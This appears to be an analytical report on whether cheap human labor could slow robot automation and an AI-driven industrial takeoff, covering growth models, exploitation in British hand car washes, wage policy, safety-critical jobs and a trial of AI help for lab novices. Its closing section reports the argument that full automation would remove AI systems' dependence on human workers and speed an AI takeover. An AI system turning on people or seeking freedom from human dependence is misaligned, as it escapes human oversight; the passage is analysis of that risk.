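Setting each factor at 1.5 seems a safer guess, and would raise output about 3.4-fold. Over five years, that would be growth of about 28% a year, compared with 58% for a tenfold rise. Either would be far faster than any large economy has ever grown.

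Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* reaches a similar range using a different method, based on the share of tasks people can do remotely and how well remote work substitutes for on-site work. Automating all remote work doubles the economy in the most cautious case and makes it more than ten times as large in the case the author finds more likely. These figures are for total output, so they support the tenfold figure for physical output only loosely. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* also objects to using data from the COVID pandemic to judge how well remote work can replace on-site work, because the tasks that went remote then were the ones best suited to it.

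### How fast a fully automated economy could double

Every five years the US government asks businesses what they buy and from whom, and assembles the answers into input-output tables. The entry for aluminum smelting, for example, might show how much electricity, ore and machining goes into the metal. Companion tables record the buildings and equipment each industry holds. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses these tables to work out how fast an economy without human workers could grow. Leaving out consumption and trade, each industry's output has only three uses:

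**Output = materials for other industries + replacements for worn-out equipment + new equipment and buildings**

Binder replaces wages with the cost of robots and computing, then finds the fastest rate at which all industries can grow together. For example, suppose a hypothetical economy has a single industry, which uses $50 of materials and $80 of equipment to make $100 of goods a year, and $8 of the equipment wears out each year. That leaves $42 for more equipment, so the economy can grow at a rate of about 0.52 a year and double in about 16 months.

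Today's economies grow far more slowly because extra factories would have nobody to staff them. People consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If factories could also make their own workers, the economy could reinvest nearly everything.

The table gives Binder's results for 398 American industries that run their equipment for as many hours as they do now.

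| Assumption | Growth rate per year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and AI cost nothing | 0.61 | 1.1 |
| Robots cost $30,000 and AI costs what Binder expects | 0.56 | 1.2 |
| Robots and AI cost ten times as much | 0.33 | 2.1 |
| Expected costs, plus scarcer resources and construction delays | 0.45 | 1.5 |
| The same, with people consuming part of the output | 0.23 | 3.0 |

Binder says that making robots and chips ten times as expensive would not change the growth rate significantly. In the fastest-growing economy, robot makers and data centers account for about 2% of output, compared with about 20% for construction and 17% for machinery. But the table shows the growth rate falling by about 40%, which after ten years would leave the economy a tenth as large as it would otherwise be. The change is insignificant only by comparison with today's economies, which take roughly 30 years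 to double.

Once robots can do all the work, how fast they multiply depends on what it takes to make them, not on human wages. Low wages can affect how soon employers start buying robots, but they have little effect on how fast a robot economy grows afterwards.

Davidson and Hadshar get a similar answer from simpler data. American manufacturers produce about half the value of their buildings and equipment each year, which suggests a doubling time of about two years. Better management by AI might cut that by a factor of two to four.

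Binder's rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, whereas today's makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, energy output takes 4.3 years to double the first time, 1.9 years the second and 1.5 years the third. Some readers replied that advanced chip factories could delay the whole expansion. Binder doubts this but had not studied chips in detail. The third part, however, finds that production methods designed for robots could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months.

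All of this assumes AGI. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) also model milder scenarios in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. In the mildest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030, and hardly anyone has to change jobs.

### When people run short

Some tasks may still need people. Binder argues that this delays growth less than it seems, because the people whom machines replace can do the tasks that are left. If people have to do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers:

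**Growth before workers run short = 1 ÷ share of tasks that need people**

A 20-fold increase in output takes 4.3 doublings, or 4.3 years if output doubles yearly. If people have to do a third of the tasks, output can only triple, which takes 1.6 years at that rate. This is roughly what would happen if robots could do none of the hands-on work, since Binder classes 33% of industrial labor as hands-on.

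| Tasks that need people | Possible growth | Years if output doubles yearly | Years if it doubles every 2.1 years | Years from today's mix of industries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 20-fold | 4.3 | 9.1 | About 9.5 |
| 1 in 3 | 3-fold | 1.6 | 3.3 | About 5.5 |

The last column follows Binder's path for energy output. Binder expects AI to have worked out how to automate the remaining tasks by the time output has grown 20-fold. That is plausible over nine years, but much less plausible if people still do a third of the work and labor runs short within two years.

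Displaced office workers would delay the labor shortage. Suppose a quarter of a country's workers are in industry and half of the rest move into it, giving industry 2.5 times as many workers. If a third of industry's tasks need people, output can grow 7.5-fold before workers run short, instead of threefold. That takes 2.9 years if output doubles every year. If AI direction also doubles each worker's productivity, output can grow 15-fold, which takes 3.9 years. Each doubling of the work people can do delays the shortage by one more doubling of output. In this respect, a large supply of cheap workers speeds up a takeoff.

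The arithmetic assumes that anyone can do the remaining tasks, which may include repairing machinery in cramped places or working by feel. If only one person in five could learn them, a country that needed people for one task in 20 could grow fourfold, rather than 20-fold, before running short of workers who could do them. That would happen after two years.

Once workers run short, output can keep growing, but not as fast as the number of machines. Jones and Tonetti model the tasks that still need workers as weak links, which keep total output finite even if output of everything else is unlimited. A shortage would also raise pay for those tasks, making it more profitable to automate them. How quickly companies could do so depends on whether a machine is ready, as one was for California's tomatoes but not for Southern cotton. If years of cheap labor had discouraged companies from developing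 robots for the last tasks, growth would slow just when those robots were most valuable. This seems the most likely way for cheap labor to lengthen a takeoff.

### If physical work stays human for decades

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, considers a much longer wait. In Restrepo's model, machines can do any essential task given enough computing power, and workers' share of total income eventually falls toward zero. Bara separates cognitive from physical tasks and assumes that replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as replacing an hour of cognitive work (10²¹ operations compared with 10¹⁴). Machines can take over a kind of work when the world's computing power is enough to cover all of its hours:

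**Computing needed = operations per hour of human work × hours of human work**

In Bara's example, people work a billion hours a year, and computing power starts at 10²² operations a year and grows by 22% annually. Cognitive work needs 10²³ operations, so machines take it over after 11.5 years. Physical work needs 10³⁰, so machines take it over after about 92 years. For the 80 years in between, workers keep about half of all income, because physical work has half the weight in production in the example. If some essential physical task could never be automated, workers would keep that share permanently.

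Even so, output grows by about 10% a year during those 80 years, because more cognitive output partly makes up for the fixed amount of physical work. This result depends on the production function Bara chose. In Kording and Marinescu's baseline model, where cognitive and physical output are harder to substitute for each other, total output approaches a ceiling instead.

The example's dates aren't reliable. A billion hours is a year's work for only about 500,000 full-time employees. Bara's introduction gives the starting figure of 10²² as operations per second, but the example treats it as operations per year. Converting it to a yearly total cuts the wait for physical automation from 92 years to about six. With a billion physical workers instead of 500,000, the wait rises to about 44 years, or about 13 if computing power also doubled every year. Robots also lack things other than computing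 power.

The model is more useful for showing how a shortage of physical workers would affect pay. If workers keep receiving half of total income as the economy grows, their pay rises as fast as output, so their labor doesn't stay cheap. Low pay for physical work would suggest that a shortage of workers is not yet limiting growth. By the time it is, high pay would give employers a strong reason to buy robots.

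### Which delays would lengthen a takeoff

How much a delay in robots matters depends on which industries it affects.

| Where cheap labor holds robots back | Rough effect on a takeoff |
|---|---|
| Consumer services only | Up to about a year |
| Factories, construction, mining and power as well | Under a year if pay falls by 18%, and two to four years if it falls by two-thirds |
| One country, while others automate | Little for the world, but that country could fall far behind |

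#### Consumer services

Cleaners, cooks and babysitters could undercut robots for many years with little effect on how fast factories build more factories. If service businesses would otherwise have bought half of all robots, losing those sales would put robot makers one doubling behind on the experience curve, or about a year behind if production doubles yearly. Robots would then cost about 25% more, which barely changes Binder's growth rate. Measured GDP would grow more slowly than physical output, because human services would take up a larger share of people's spending.

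#### Industry and robot building

Low pay in factories and on building sites would matter more. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, a post about poor countries after advanced AI, has a simple formula for the delay:

**Delay = years for machine costs to halve × number of halvings needed to match human labor**

If robot prices halve every three years, the post's figure, an 18% fall in pay delays robots by a little under a year, and a fall from $30 to $10 an hour delays them by nearly five. The American minimum-wage evidence implies similar delays. If prices fell only as fast as they have for industrial robots, the longer delay would be about four times as long, but they would probably fall much faster than that if AI did the engineering and factories made robots by the million.

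A five-year delay in robots would lengthen the takeoff by less than five years. If robots could have doubled output every year, the economy misses five doublings. AI-directed workers make up about 1.7 of them if they raise output 3.4-fold and 3.3 if they raise it tenfold, which leaves the economy between 1.7 and 3.3 years behind. Some of that gain would have happened anyway, because AI would also manage robot factories better, so the economy could be four years behind. The lag could be longer still if nobody had developed robots for the last tasks left to automate.

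Pay is also unlikely to fall by two-thirds while a construction boom lasts.

#### Savings

Low pay could also slow growth by reducing savings. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, point out that workers' savings help pay for automation, and that automation can shrink those savings by cutting workers' income. They call the point at which income from machines can finance further automation by itself "breakaway". Before that point, replacing workers quickly could leave too little savings to finance more automation. But income also shifts to the owners of machines, whose savings can make up the difference.

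Edhan and Hellman don't estimate how long the problem would last, but going by Binder's figures, a large fall in savings might add about two years to the first doubling of energy output. With factories running around the clock and savings near today's rate, that doubling would take about 3.8 years. If people consumed 80% of output, it would take nearly six.

### When one country holds back

Cheap labor would slow some countries more than others. Binder argues that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles yearly means four times the output. At that rate, a country whose robots arrived five years late would have 1/32 the output of a rival that began at the same size. If output doubled every 2.1 years, it would have about a fifth. These figures ignore whatever AI-directed workers added in the meantime.

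Rivalry would therefore give governments a reason to override the market. A warehouse owner who pays workers $10 an hour has no reason to buy an expensive robot, but a defense ministry that sees a rival's factories doubling does. It could subsidize robots, as Chinese cities and provinces already have, or order them for its own arsenals. Binder similarly argues that if one country bans robots, its rivals still gain from using them, and that even an agreement between the United States and China would have to stop everyone else. Competition would also push countries to reinvest more. If economies can grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, a country that reinvests everything would have an economy about twice as large after two years as one that reinvests half.

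However, technology spreads between countries. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes a hypothetical American AI that tells German workers how to build robots with the machines already in their factories. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so AI companies would make more money by selling their services abroad than by keeping them at home. If they sold abroad, cheap, capable workers would attract investment, and robots might spread from the places with the most people to build them.

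A leader would also need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else, since the others could trade among themselves. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and the post suggests that a similar change could take the United States to about 70%. It tentatively concludes that a leader could pull away only with a deliberate, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology.

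*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, simulates a leader and a follower 4,000 times with different assumptions. The gap between them closes in about 20% of the runs. The leader becomes 100 times richer within 20 years in 39% to 62% of the runs, depending on how long its head start lasts and how quickly investment responds. In 96% of those extreme cases, the leader's advantage in AI is self-reinforcing. The percentages are not probabilities, because the simulations draw values at random from wide ranges, some of which are guesses. The simulations also assume that AGI can replace human labor perfectly, which rules out any effect from tasks that still need people.

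Poor countries are the most likely to fall behind because of low pay. In an example from the post on catch-up growth, a robot that saves an employer $15,000 a year in Seattle loses an employer $48,000 a year in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi. The post's central scenario assumes a ten-year lag in automation, which leaves average incomes in the developing world at about a fifth of what they would have been without the lag.

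This difference could narrow if AI pushes office workers into physical jobs. Rich countries have more office workers to displace, so their pay for physical work has further to fall. Cheap labor may slow automation less in China than in the United States or Malawi, since China has automated heavily despite fairly low pay. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* (Forethought) discusses whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI but still win the race to build an automated industry.

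## Exploitation of workers who compete with machines on price

A worker who keeps a job only because a robot would cost more can't ask for much of a raise, because above the break-even wage the employer would do better to buy the machine. Employers can also keep machines out by illegally cutting labor costs. This happened on a large scale in Britain, where hand car washes took business from automatic washes that already worked well, most of them partly by breaking the law.

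### How British car washing went back to hands

Hand car washes barely existed in Britain before 2004, according to the UK's Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner. BBC News' *Hand car washes should be licensed say MPs* reported that they made up 80% of the car wash sector by 2018. Petrol stations lost 1,100 automatic washes in the decade to 2016, according to the trade magazine Forecourt Trader. That was probably about a quarter of their automatic washes, since a trade body's chairman told the House of Commons Environmental Audit Committee that about 3,150 were left (*Oral evidence*, 2018).

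Clark (2018), in *Abandoned spaces and technology displacement by labour*, studied 46 hand car washes in two English cities. Twenty occupied closed petrol stations, and ten operated at open stations that also had a mechanical wash. At many of the washes on or beside open stations, the machines stood idle while drivers queued for a hand wash. Clark concluded that hand labor had displaced machines, directly or indirectly, at 36 of the 46 sites.

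Low pay was only part of the reason hand car washes displaced many automatic ones. Supermarkets selling cheap fuel had put many independent petrol stations out of business, along with their automatic washes, and the surviving stations could earn more from a small shop than from a car wash. Drivers also liked to watch the work, and people clean alloy wheels better than machines do. The best evidence of drivers' preferences comes from stations that had both kinds of wash, because drivers there could choose. About 500 station owners in England brought hand washers onto their forecourts to keep up with local competition.

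### What inspectors and researchers found

Clark told the Environmental Audit Committee that none of the 45 car washes studied in detail paid the legal minimum wage. Pay was typically about 15% below the minimum, then £6.50 an hour. Many workers wore running shoes instead of waterproof boots, and hospital staff described workers with trench foot and burns from wheel-cleaning acid.

Some cases were much worse. An electric shock killed a worker showering in the converted shipping container where he lived on site. Akilah Jardine, a slavery researcher at the University of Nottingham, described workers who had to live on coins they vacuumed out of customers' cars. Some employers kept workers' passports, and some workers or their families were paying off debts for the journey to Britain.

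In the year to May 2017, car washes accounted for 80 of the 297 cases (27%) that the Modern Slavery Helpline referred to the government's labor abuse agency. That figure may overstate their share of forced labor, because the public often sees car washes but rarely sees inside farms or private homes. Clark thought that trafficking was real but not typical, and that most workers were routinely underpaid and lost holiday pay.

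Later inspections found similar problems. In June 2022 officers visited more than 500 hand car washes, and the GLAA, the labor abuse agency, listed missing contracts, unpaid taxes and a lack of protective equipment among the problems. *Car Wash Code of Practice Project Summary* (Sayers, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) reported on 36 washes in Leicester, Norfolk and Suffolk. None met the legal minimum standards for running the business, and working conditions had hardly improved six weeks later. The team had picked the sites most likely to break the rules, so the result doesn't describe the whole trade. Nobody the team met reported being forced to work, though people under threat are unlikely to tell a stranger on a short visit.

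The voluntary scheme behind those audits has since closed. In an appeal published in *Washing away labour exploitation in Britain's hand car washes* (Breese, 2024), researchers at Nottingham Trent University still described wage theft in the trade as endemic.

### How breaking the law beats a machine

An employer who pays below the legal minimum lowers the price a machine has to beat. Suppose a cleaning robot has a break-even wage of $15 an hour and the legal minimum is $16. The robot is cheaper than any lawfully paid worker, but an employer who pays $9 in cash undercuts both the robot and employers who obey the law.

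Hand car washes saved on much more than pay. A company that runs lawful hand washes calculated that it had to charge about £6.40 per car to break even in 2018, when many washes charged about £5. Even if wages were the only cost, paying workers 15% less would lower the break-even price only to £5.44, still more than £5. The chairman of the petrol retailers' association told Forecourt Trader that many hand washes paid no taxes or environmental charges and had no permits. His members compete with hand washes, but the researchers found many of the same violations.

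Underpaying workers is profitable if the risk of getting caught is small. In September 2026 Britain named nearly 660 employers that had paid less than the minimum wage. They returned about £4 million to 27,000 workers and faced £7 million in penalties, according to Business Quarter's *Hundreds named over minimum wage underpayments* (2026). These employers therefore lost £2.75 for each £1 they had underpaid, and at that rate underpaying is profitable on average if the chance of getting caught is below about 36%. This calculation leaves out damage to an employer's reputation, and some of the underpayments were small payroll discrepancies. Clark saw almost no inspections of any kind during the fieldwork, and MPs found only 14 minimum wage prosecutions since 1999.

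Clark said that hand washes of this kind were rare in Germany, which also has migrants looking for work, because the authorities would shut one down within days, if only for breaking water rules. This suggests that weak enforcement mattered at least as much as the supply of cheap labor. Hand washes can also survive while obeying the law. Tesco, a supermarket chain, banned independent washers from its car parks and brought in a contractor that Clark thought treated its staff normally.

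### Low-paid work around robots

Robots also create low-paid jobs. In Manila, remote operators monitor robots that restock shelves in Japanese convenience stores, and take control with a headset when a robot drops something. Rest of World, a technology news site, reported in 2025 that the operators earned about $250 to $315 a month and each monitored around 50 robots. At roughly $1.70 an hour, an operator adds less than 4 cents to the cost of an hour of robot work. An American operator on $35 an hour would add 70 cents, so low pay saves the employer little at this ratio.

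The operator's location matters a great deal when each robot needs its own operator. A $25,000 Chinese humanoid working 120 hours a week costs about $3.20 an hour, including maintenance. An operator in Manila raises that to about $4.90, while an American operator raises it to more than $38. If the robot worked at half a person's pace, it would cost about $10 with the Manila operator to do the work a person does in an hour. A displaced office worker in Ohio could then be competing with a low-paid worker in the Philippines for a job stacking shelves in Ohio, and neither Ohio's minimum wage nor American immigration law would apply to the operator. Few humanoids can do such work reliably yet, even with a person guiding them.

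Other people make the recordings used to teach robots to move. The Los Angeles Times described workers in southern India in 2025 who folded towels with cameras strapped to their foreheads. Conditions depend partly on how employers count the work. At the training center in Liuzhou, novices need about six times as many attempts as experienced trainers to record a usable movement. If the center paid only for usable movements, a novice would earn about a sixth as much as an experienced trainer for the same number of attempts. A company can also pay a worker once for a recording, then use it for years or sell it. The robots trained on it may later compete for that worker's other jobs.

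AI agents have begun to hire people directly. RentAHuman, a website that opened in early 2026, lets agents pay people to run errands or attend events. A Wired reporter who signed up found little there except promotional work for AI start-ups, so the market is tiny so far. If it grows, it could become a problem for labor law, because minimum wage laws apply to employers, and an errand runner may not know which person or company is behind the agent.

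### Why displaced workers may accept bad terms

Suppose a robot can do an hour's worth of human work for $14, and the worker's next best option, such as another job or public support, is worth $9 an hour. Pay will settle between $9 and $14, depending on whether the employer or the worker can more easily refuse a deal.

A large influx of displaced workers strengthens the employer's position. A warehouse with 50 applicants for each opening can replace a good picker more cheaply than one with two, so it has less reason to respond to a threat to quit or a complaint about unpaid overtime. Unions can counter this by bargaining for everyone, but strikes are harder to win when many other people need the work. Falling robot prices also lower the most an employer will pay workers.

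Most displaced office workers would be less vulnerable than the car washers. Witnesses told the Environmental Audit Committee that washers avoided the authorities because of their immigration status, and that many had found their jobs through middlemen from their own communities. A former accountant with citizenship can report an employer without fear of deportation, but may still decide not to if they are behind on the mortgage.

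Real-time AI monitoring could further weaken workers' bargaining power. Employers today sometimes pay more than they have to because they can't watch everyone, and a worker with a good wage to lose is less likely to slack off. An employer whose AI system records every pause has less need to pay extra. If AI supplies the know-how, experience also counts for less, and a new hire can replace an experienced worker within days. Even if AI direction raised output by much less than Forethought's tenfold estimate, the gain would be large, but such easily replaced workers would probably get little of it.

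The same recordings could help workers prove that an employer had cheated them of hours or ignored a safety hazard. Workers would need the right to see and keep the data, which employers have little reason to offer.

### Whether a poor job is better than none

People who defend low-paid work argue that workers who take a bad job must find it better than the alternatives, so closing it down leaves them worse off. Jardine told MPs that some car washers did not see themselves as victims, because they earned more and had better conditions than at home. Some who did feel exploited still refused official help because it treated them as victims when they wanted to earn money. Clark found that some workers used the car wash as a step toward a regular job.

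Philosophers call a stronger version of this argument the nonworseness claim. An employer does nothing wrong by hiring nobody. Hiring someone at low pay leaves both the employer and the worker better off than not hiring, so it seems odd to call it morally worse.

The usual reply is that an agreement can benefit both sides and still be unfair. If a boat captain demands a drowning man's house in exchange for a rope, the man will agree because drowning is worse. He will be better off, but the captain has still taken advantage of him. Defenders answer that the captain had a duty to rescue the man, while no employer has a duty to hire a particular person. But that difference doesn't settle how an employer and a worker should divide the gain once they do make a deal. In the example above, pay of $9 gives the whole $5 gain to the employer, and pay of $12 gives the worker most of it.

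The defense also fails by its own standard in the worst cases, because someone whose employer holds their passport, or threatens to report them to the immigration authorities, hasn't freely chosen to stay. It is doubtful that workers freely accepted much of the routine underpayment either, since many didn't know what the law entitled them to. Sayers and colleagues found an almost complete lack of information about employment rights at the sites they visited.

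Competition with robots makes the dispute harder to settle. Critics of low pay usually want employers to pay more, which employers with high profits can do. But once the robot costs $8, an employer can't pay $12 for long without losing business to competitors that use robots. A decent income for the worker then has to come partly from elsewhere, and the owners of the machines that displaced people from office work are an obvious source.

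### Policies that protect pay

A minimum wage encourages employers to buy robots, as does any other protection that raises the cost of a worker, such as a paid break or safer equipment. The harm depends on how soon employers would have bought the robots anyway and how easily the workers can find other jobs.

Suppose a robot can do an hour's worth of human work for $20, its price falls 10% a year, and pay without a minimum wage has fallen to $10 an hour. The robot becomes as cheap as the worker after about 6.6 years, or after about 2.7 years if there is a $15 minimum wage. With the minimum wage, a full-time worker earns about $27,000 more before being replaced, then loses about $77,000 over the following nearly four years if no other job turns up. The worker earns more overall with the minimum wage if they find another job paying at least $10 an hour within about 16 months, which is less likely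 when more displaced people are looking for work.

An income top-up avoids some of this loss. If a robot costs $14 an hour and 100 cleaners each earn $10 an hour, bringing them up to $15 with public money costs $500 an hour, and they keep their jobs. A $15 minimum wage would lead the employer to buy robots, and replacing the same income for all 100 would cost $1,500 an hour, though they would have their time to themselves. With a top-up, however, employers with plenty of applicants could cut pay to $7 and let the government make up the difference. A minimum wage a little below the robot's cost, say $13, would limit that, but the robot's cost differs between workplaces and falls every year, so no single minimum would fit for long. A basic income would strengthen workers' bargaining power more than a top-up would, since they could turn down a bad job.

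Stricter enforcement also favors machines, and this may be starting to happen in car washing. Forecourt Trader's *FOCUS ON CAR WASH & VALETING* reports that automatic washing is making a comeback as hand washes close. It quotes the Car Wash Association's estimate that the number of hand washes has dropped from possibly 20,000 before the pandemic to 5,000 or 6,000. Some of that drop probably comes from better counting, since the earlier figures were guesses. If the comeback is real, some hand-wash workers have lost jobs that broke the law but paid better than the work they had at home.

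Enforcement can hurt workers or their employers, depending on what inspectors look for. From July 2024 to the end of 2025, the British government carried out more than 17,400 raids against illegal working and made more than 12,300 arrests, according to the Home Office's *Illegal working raids reach highest level in UK history*. Raids that end in deportation give underpaid migrants a reason to hide from the officials who could recover their wages. Fines on the businesses have had little effect so far. Forecourt Trader reported £2.38 million in fines on hand car washes for illegal working in the last quarter of 2025, but the Car Wash Association, quoted in Honest John's *Tougher action needed on hand car wash illegal workers* (2025), said the government collected only 5% of the fines issued in 2024.

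Migrants would have more power to refuse bad terms if they could report underpayment without risking deportation and change employers without losing their visas. Keeping migrants out does not reliably raise pay for the workers who remain, as the end of the bracero program showed. Britain's new Fair Work Agency, which combines several older inspectorates, can pursue both underpayment and forced labor. Business Quarter's *Fair Work Agency expands exploitation enforcement powers* (2026) reports that it may also use fraud law in serious cases that fall short of slavery. Licensing would go further by checking a business before it opens. Researchers at Nottingham Trent want local councils to license every hand car wash, and note that some lawful ones make a profit.

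Pay protections are least likely to cause job losses where robots still can't do the work, as in home care. In warehouses, where robots are closer to competing on cost, the same rules could lead employers to replace workers within a few years, so those workers need income support and help finding other work at the same time.

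## Safety-critical physical work that may stay human

Low pay can keep people in cleaning and warehouse jobs even after robots can do the work. Pay matters much less in the jobs that keep data centers, power grids, nuclear plants and laboratories running safely. Wages there are small compared with the value of the equipment or the harm a mistake could do, so employers care more about whether a robot is reliable, whether it can reach the work, and whether someone is accountable when it fails.

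| Job | What machines do in 2026 | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Data center maintenance | Monitor heat and faults, move computing off failed servers | Replacing parts, repairing power and cooling equipment |
| Chip plant maintenance | Carry wafers between production machines | Opening, cleaning and adjusting those machines |
| Power grid repair | Photograph lines from drones, switch power around faults | Rebuilding lines after storms, replacing transformers |
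| Nuclear plant operation | Shut reactors down automatically, inspect highly radioactive areas | Running the control room, most maintenance |
| Laboratory biology | Dispense liquids, repeat set experiments | Trying new procedures, judging whether cells look healthy |
| Guarding sites | Watch through cameras and sensors, patrol set routes | Deciding whom to admit, confronting intruders |
| Inspection under laws or treaties | Record activity between visits, reveal broken seals | Choosing where to look, questioning staff, vouching for the findings |

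Some of the remaining work is hard to reach or depends on touch, like other repair work that is difficult for robots. Machines came early to places where people can't go. Binder notes that remote manipulators have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s. Each still needed a paid operator, so owners bought them for safety rather than to save on wages.

In other jobs, the obstacle to automation is assigning responsibility for mistakes. A reactor operator can lose a personal license, and a guard who shoots someone can face trial. If a robot made a similar mistake, its owner, manufacturer and software supplier could spend years arguing over who was to blame.

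Treaty inspection depends on trust between rivals. The host country might fear that a foreign robot was collecting military secrets, while the inspecting country would have little reason to trust data from a robot that the host supplied. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, already leaves cameras and seals in plants, but it still sends people, for reasons that have almost nothing to do with their pay.

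### What a data center's staff cost

The data center OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, shows how small the labor bill can be compared with capital spending. All eight buildings were probably running by November 2026, at a capital cost of about $31.2 billion, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. For permanent staff, the Development Corporation of Abilene's *Project Radiance* (2025) gives 400 direct jobs, while Oracle (2025), which owns the chips, expected nearly 1,700 on the campus and a nearby expansion. Early documents described by Gizmodo put average pay at $57,600 a year.

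The next table assumes that each worker costs $100,000 a year, which allows for benefits, training and some better-paid engineers. It spreads the cost of the site over five years, or about $6.2 billion a year. (The buildings will last longer, but the chips lose value quickly.)

| | 400 workers | 1,700 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of staff | $40 million | $170 million |
| Share of the site's yearly capital cost | 0.6% | 2.7% |
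| Downtime that would waste as much money | 56 hours | 239 hours |

If pay for the 400 workers halved, the owner would save $20 million a year. An extra 28 hours of downtime across the site each year would cancel that saving, before counting lost customers.

Oracle does not seem to be trying to save money on staff. The Albuquerque Journal reported that the company doubled its forecast of permanent jobs at a New Mexico site, from 750 to as many as 1,500, because AI data centers need larger teams for electrical, mechanical, server and network work. The forecast may be too high, since a company that wants local support has reason to promise many jobs, and Fortune (2026) cites a US Chamber of Commerce figure of fewer than 200 local jobs at a typical data center. If the staff turns out to be smaller than forecast, pay would matter even less.

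An owner choosing between a robot and a technician has to count mistakes as well as wages. The robot is worth using if:

**Labor cost saved > cost of the robot + (extra mistakes × cost of a mistake)**

Suppose a repair takes a technician an hour, at $50, and a mistake ruins a $30,000 chip. (Fortune gives a range of $25,000 to $40,000 for one chip.) A robot that ruins one more chip in every 100 repairs adds $300 to the cost of each repair, so the owner would reject it even if it were free and technicians cost $50 an hour rather than $10. If the robot instead ruins one fewer in every 100, it saves $300 a repair, and the owner might buy it even if technicians worked for nothing. Wages determine the choice only when the robot's and the technician's error rates are within about one mistake in 600 repairs of each other.

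Cheap labor does little to keep robots out of safety-critical jobs, and it won't keep people in them once robots make fewer mistakes than people do. Data centers are also making maintenance easier for robots, because staff often replace a whole failed module and leave the fiddly repair for a workbench.

This argument assumes that whoever chooses the worker also pays for the worker's mistakes. A data center's owner pays for ruined chips, but a laboratory that let a dangerous virus escape would pay for only a small part of the harm. The laboratory may hire cheap, poorly trained staff or buy an unreliable robot because other people bear most of the risk. Guarding has the same problem when security contractors compete on price. In these jobs, regulation and liability have to make employers as careful as a data center's owner is with expensive equipment.

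### Whether AI advice can replace laboratory skill

In biology, the difficulty of the physical work also limits who can do something dangerous. By early 2025, AI models could answer many technical questions about that work. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI systems, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks of four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of the time. The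 models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants received training only in safety and, before the groups were assigned, in how to use AI models.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), not a significant difference. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells. In that group 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without AI, and they did so about six days sooner. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show good technique.

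The trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Combining all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times.

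Poor manual skill also explains less of the failure than it first seemed to. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks. One task began with choosing DNA pieces, which participants could do entirely at a computer. In the original count, 56 people in the AI group had asked for the right pieces but only 12 completed the task, so bench work looked like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

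Models often gave wrong advice about this choice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a new trial would probably find a larger benefit. But 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed, so a lack of hands-on skill was also a barrier, although some may have run out of time.

Robots could lower this barrier by doing the bench work. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, where robots mix, bake and test powders overnight in search of new materials. The lab runs its cycle of experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. But a jammed rack or a spilled sample still stops the work, and a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem through the lab's cameras. Powders are also easier to handle than living cells.

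Progress outside the laboratory has been faster. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that researchers use AI heavily but that it helps less with experiments. If robots take over more bench work, laboratories that run experiments for remote customers will have to check carefully who is ordering what, because customers would no longer need any laboratory skill.

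### Human labor as a check on AI systems and rulers

People can refuse to do a job, and some writers on AI think this protects everyone else. Binder argues that governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which gave citizens some power over them. Rulers with enough oil money can already ignore their people, and full automation could let every government do the same.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the argument to dictators. Even a dictator relies on officials and soldiers to run the state and prevent uprisings, and these supporters can desert. An army of drones and robots that always followed orders would remove that risk.

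The argument also applies to AI systems that act against human interests. Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought write that faster growth of automated industry would let AI overthrow humanity sooner, since many routes to a takeover involve AI controlling new physical infrastructure. As long as people replace the chips and repair the power lines, an AI system that turned on them would endanger its own supply of electricity and hardware, but full automation would end that dependence.

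Refusing to work is powerful when nobody else can do the job. In May 1974, power station workers in Northern Ireland cut the electricity supply during a general strike, and the British army couldn't run the stations without them. The government fell within two weeks. But in 1981, supervisors and military controllers kept many flights going after President Reagan fired more than 11,000 striking American air traffic controllers. Refusal can also serve bad ends, since the strikers of 1974 wanted to stop Protestants and Catholics from sharing power.

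Cheap labor weakens this check even where it keeps people employed, because workers who are easy to replace can rarely risk refusing. People with harmful aims can also hire cheap workers, and AI agents have begun to do so on a small scale. Workers who see only one step of a project may have no reason to object to it. Human labor is therefore a weak safeguard by itself, but it protects more when workers understand what their site does, can report concerns without losing their jobs, and have skills that take years to replace.

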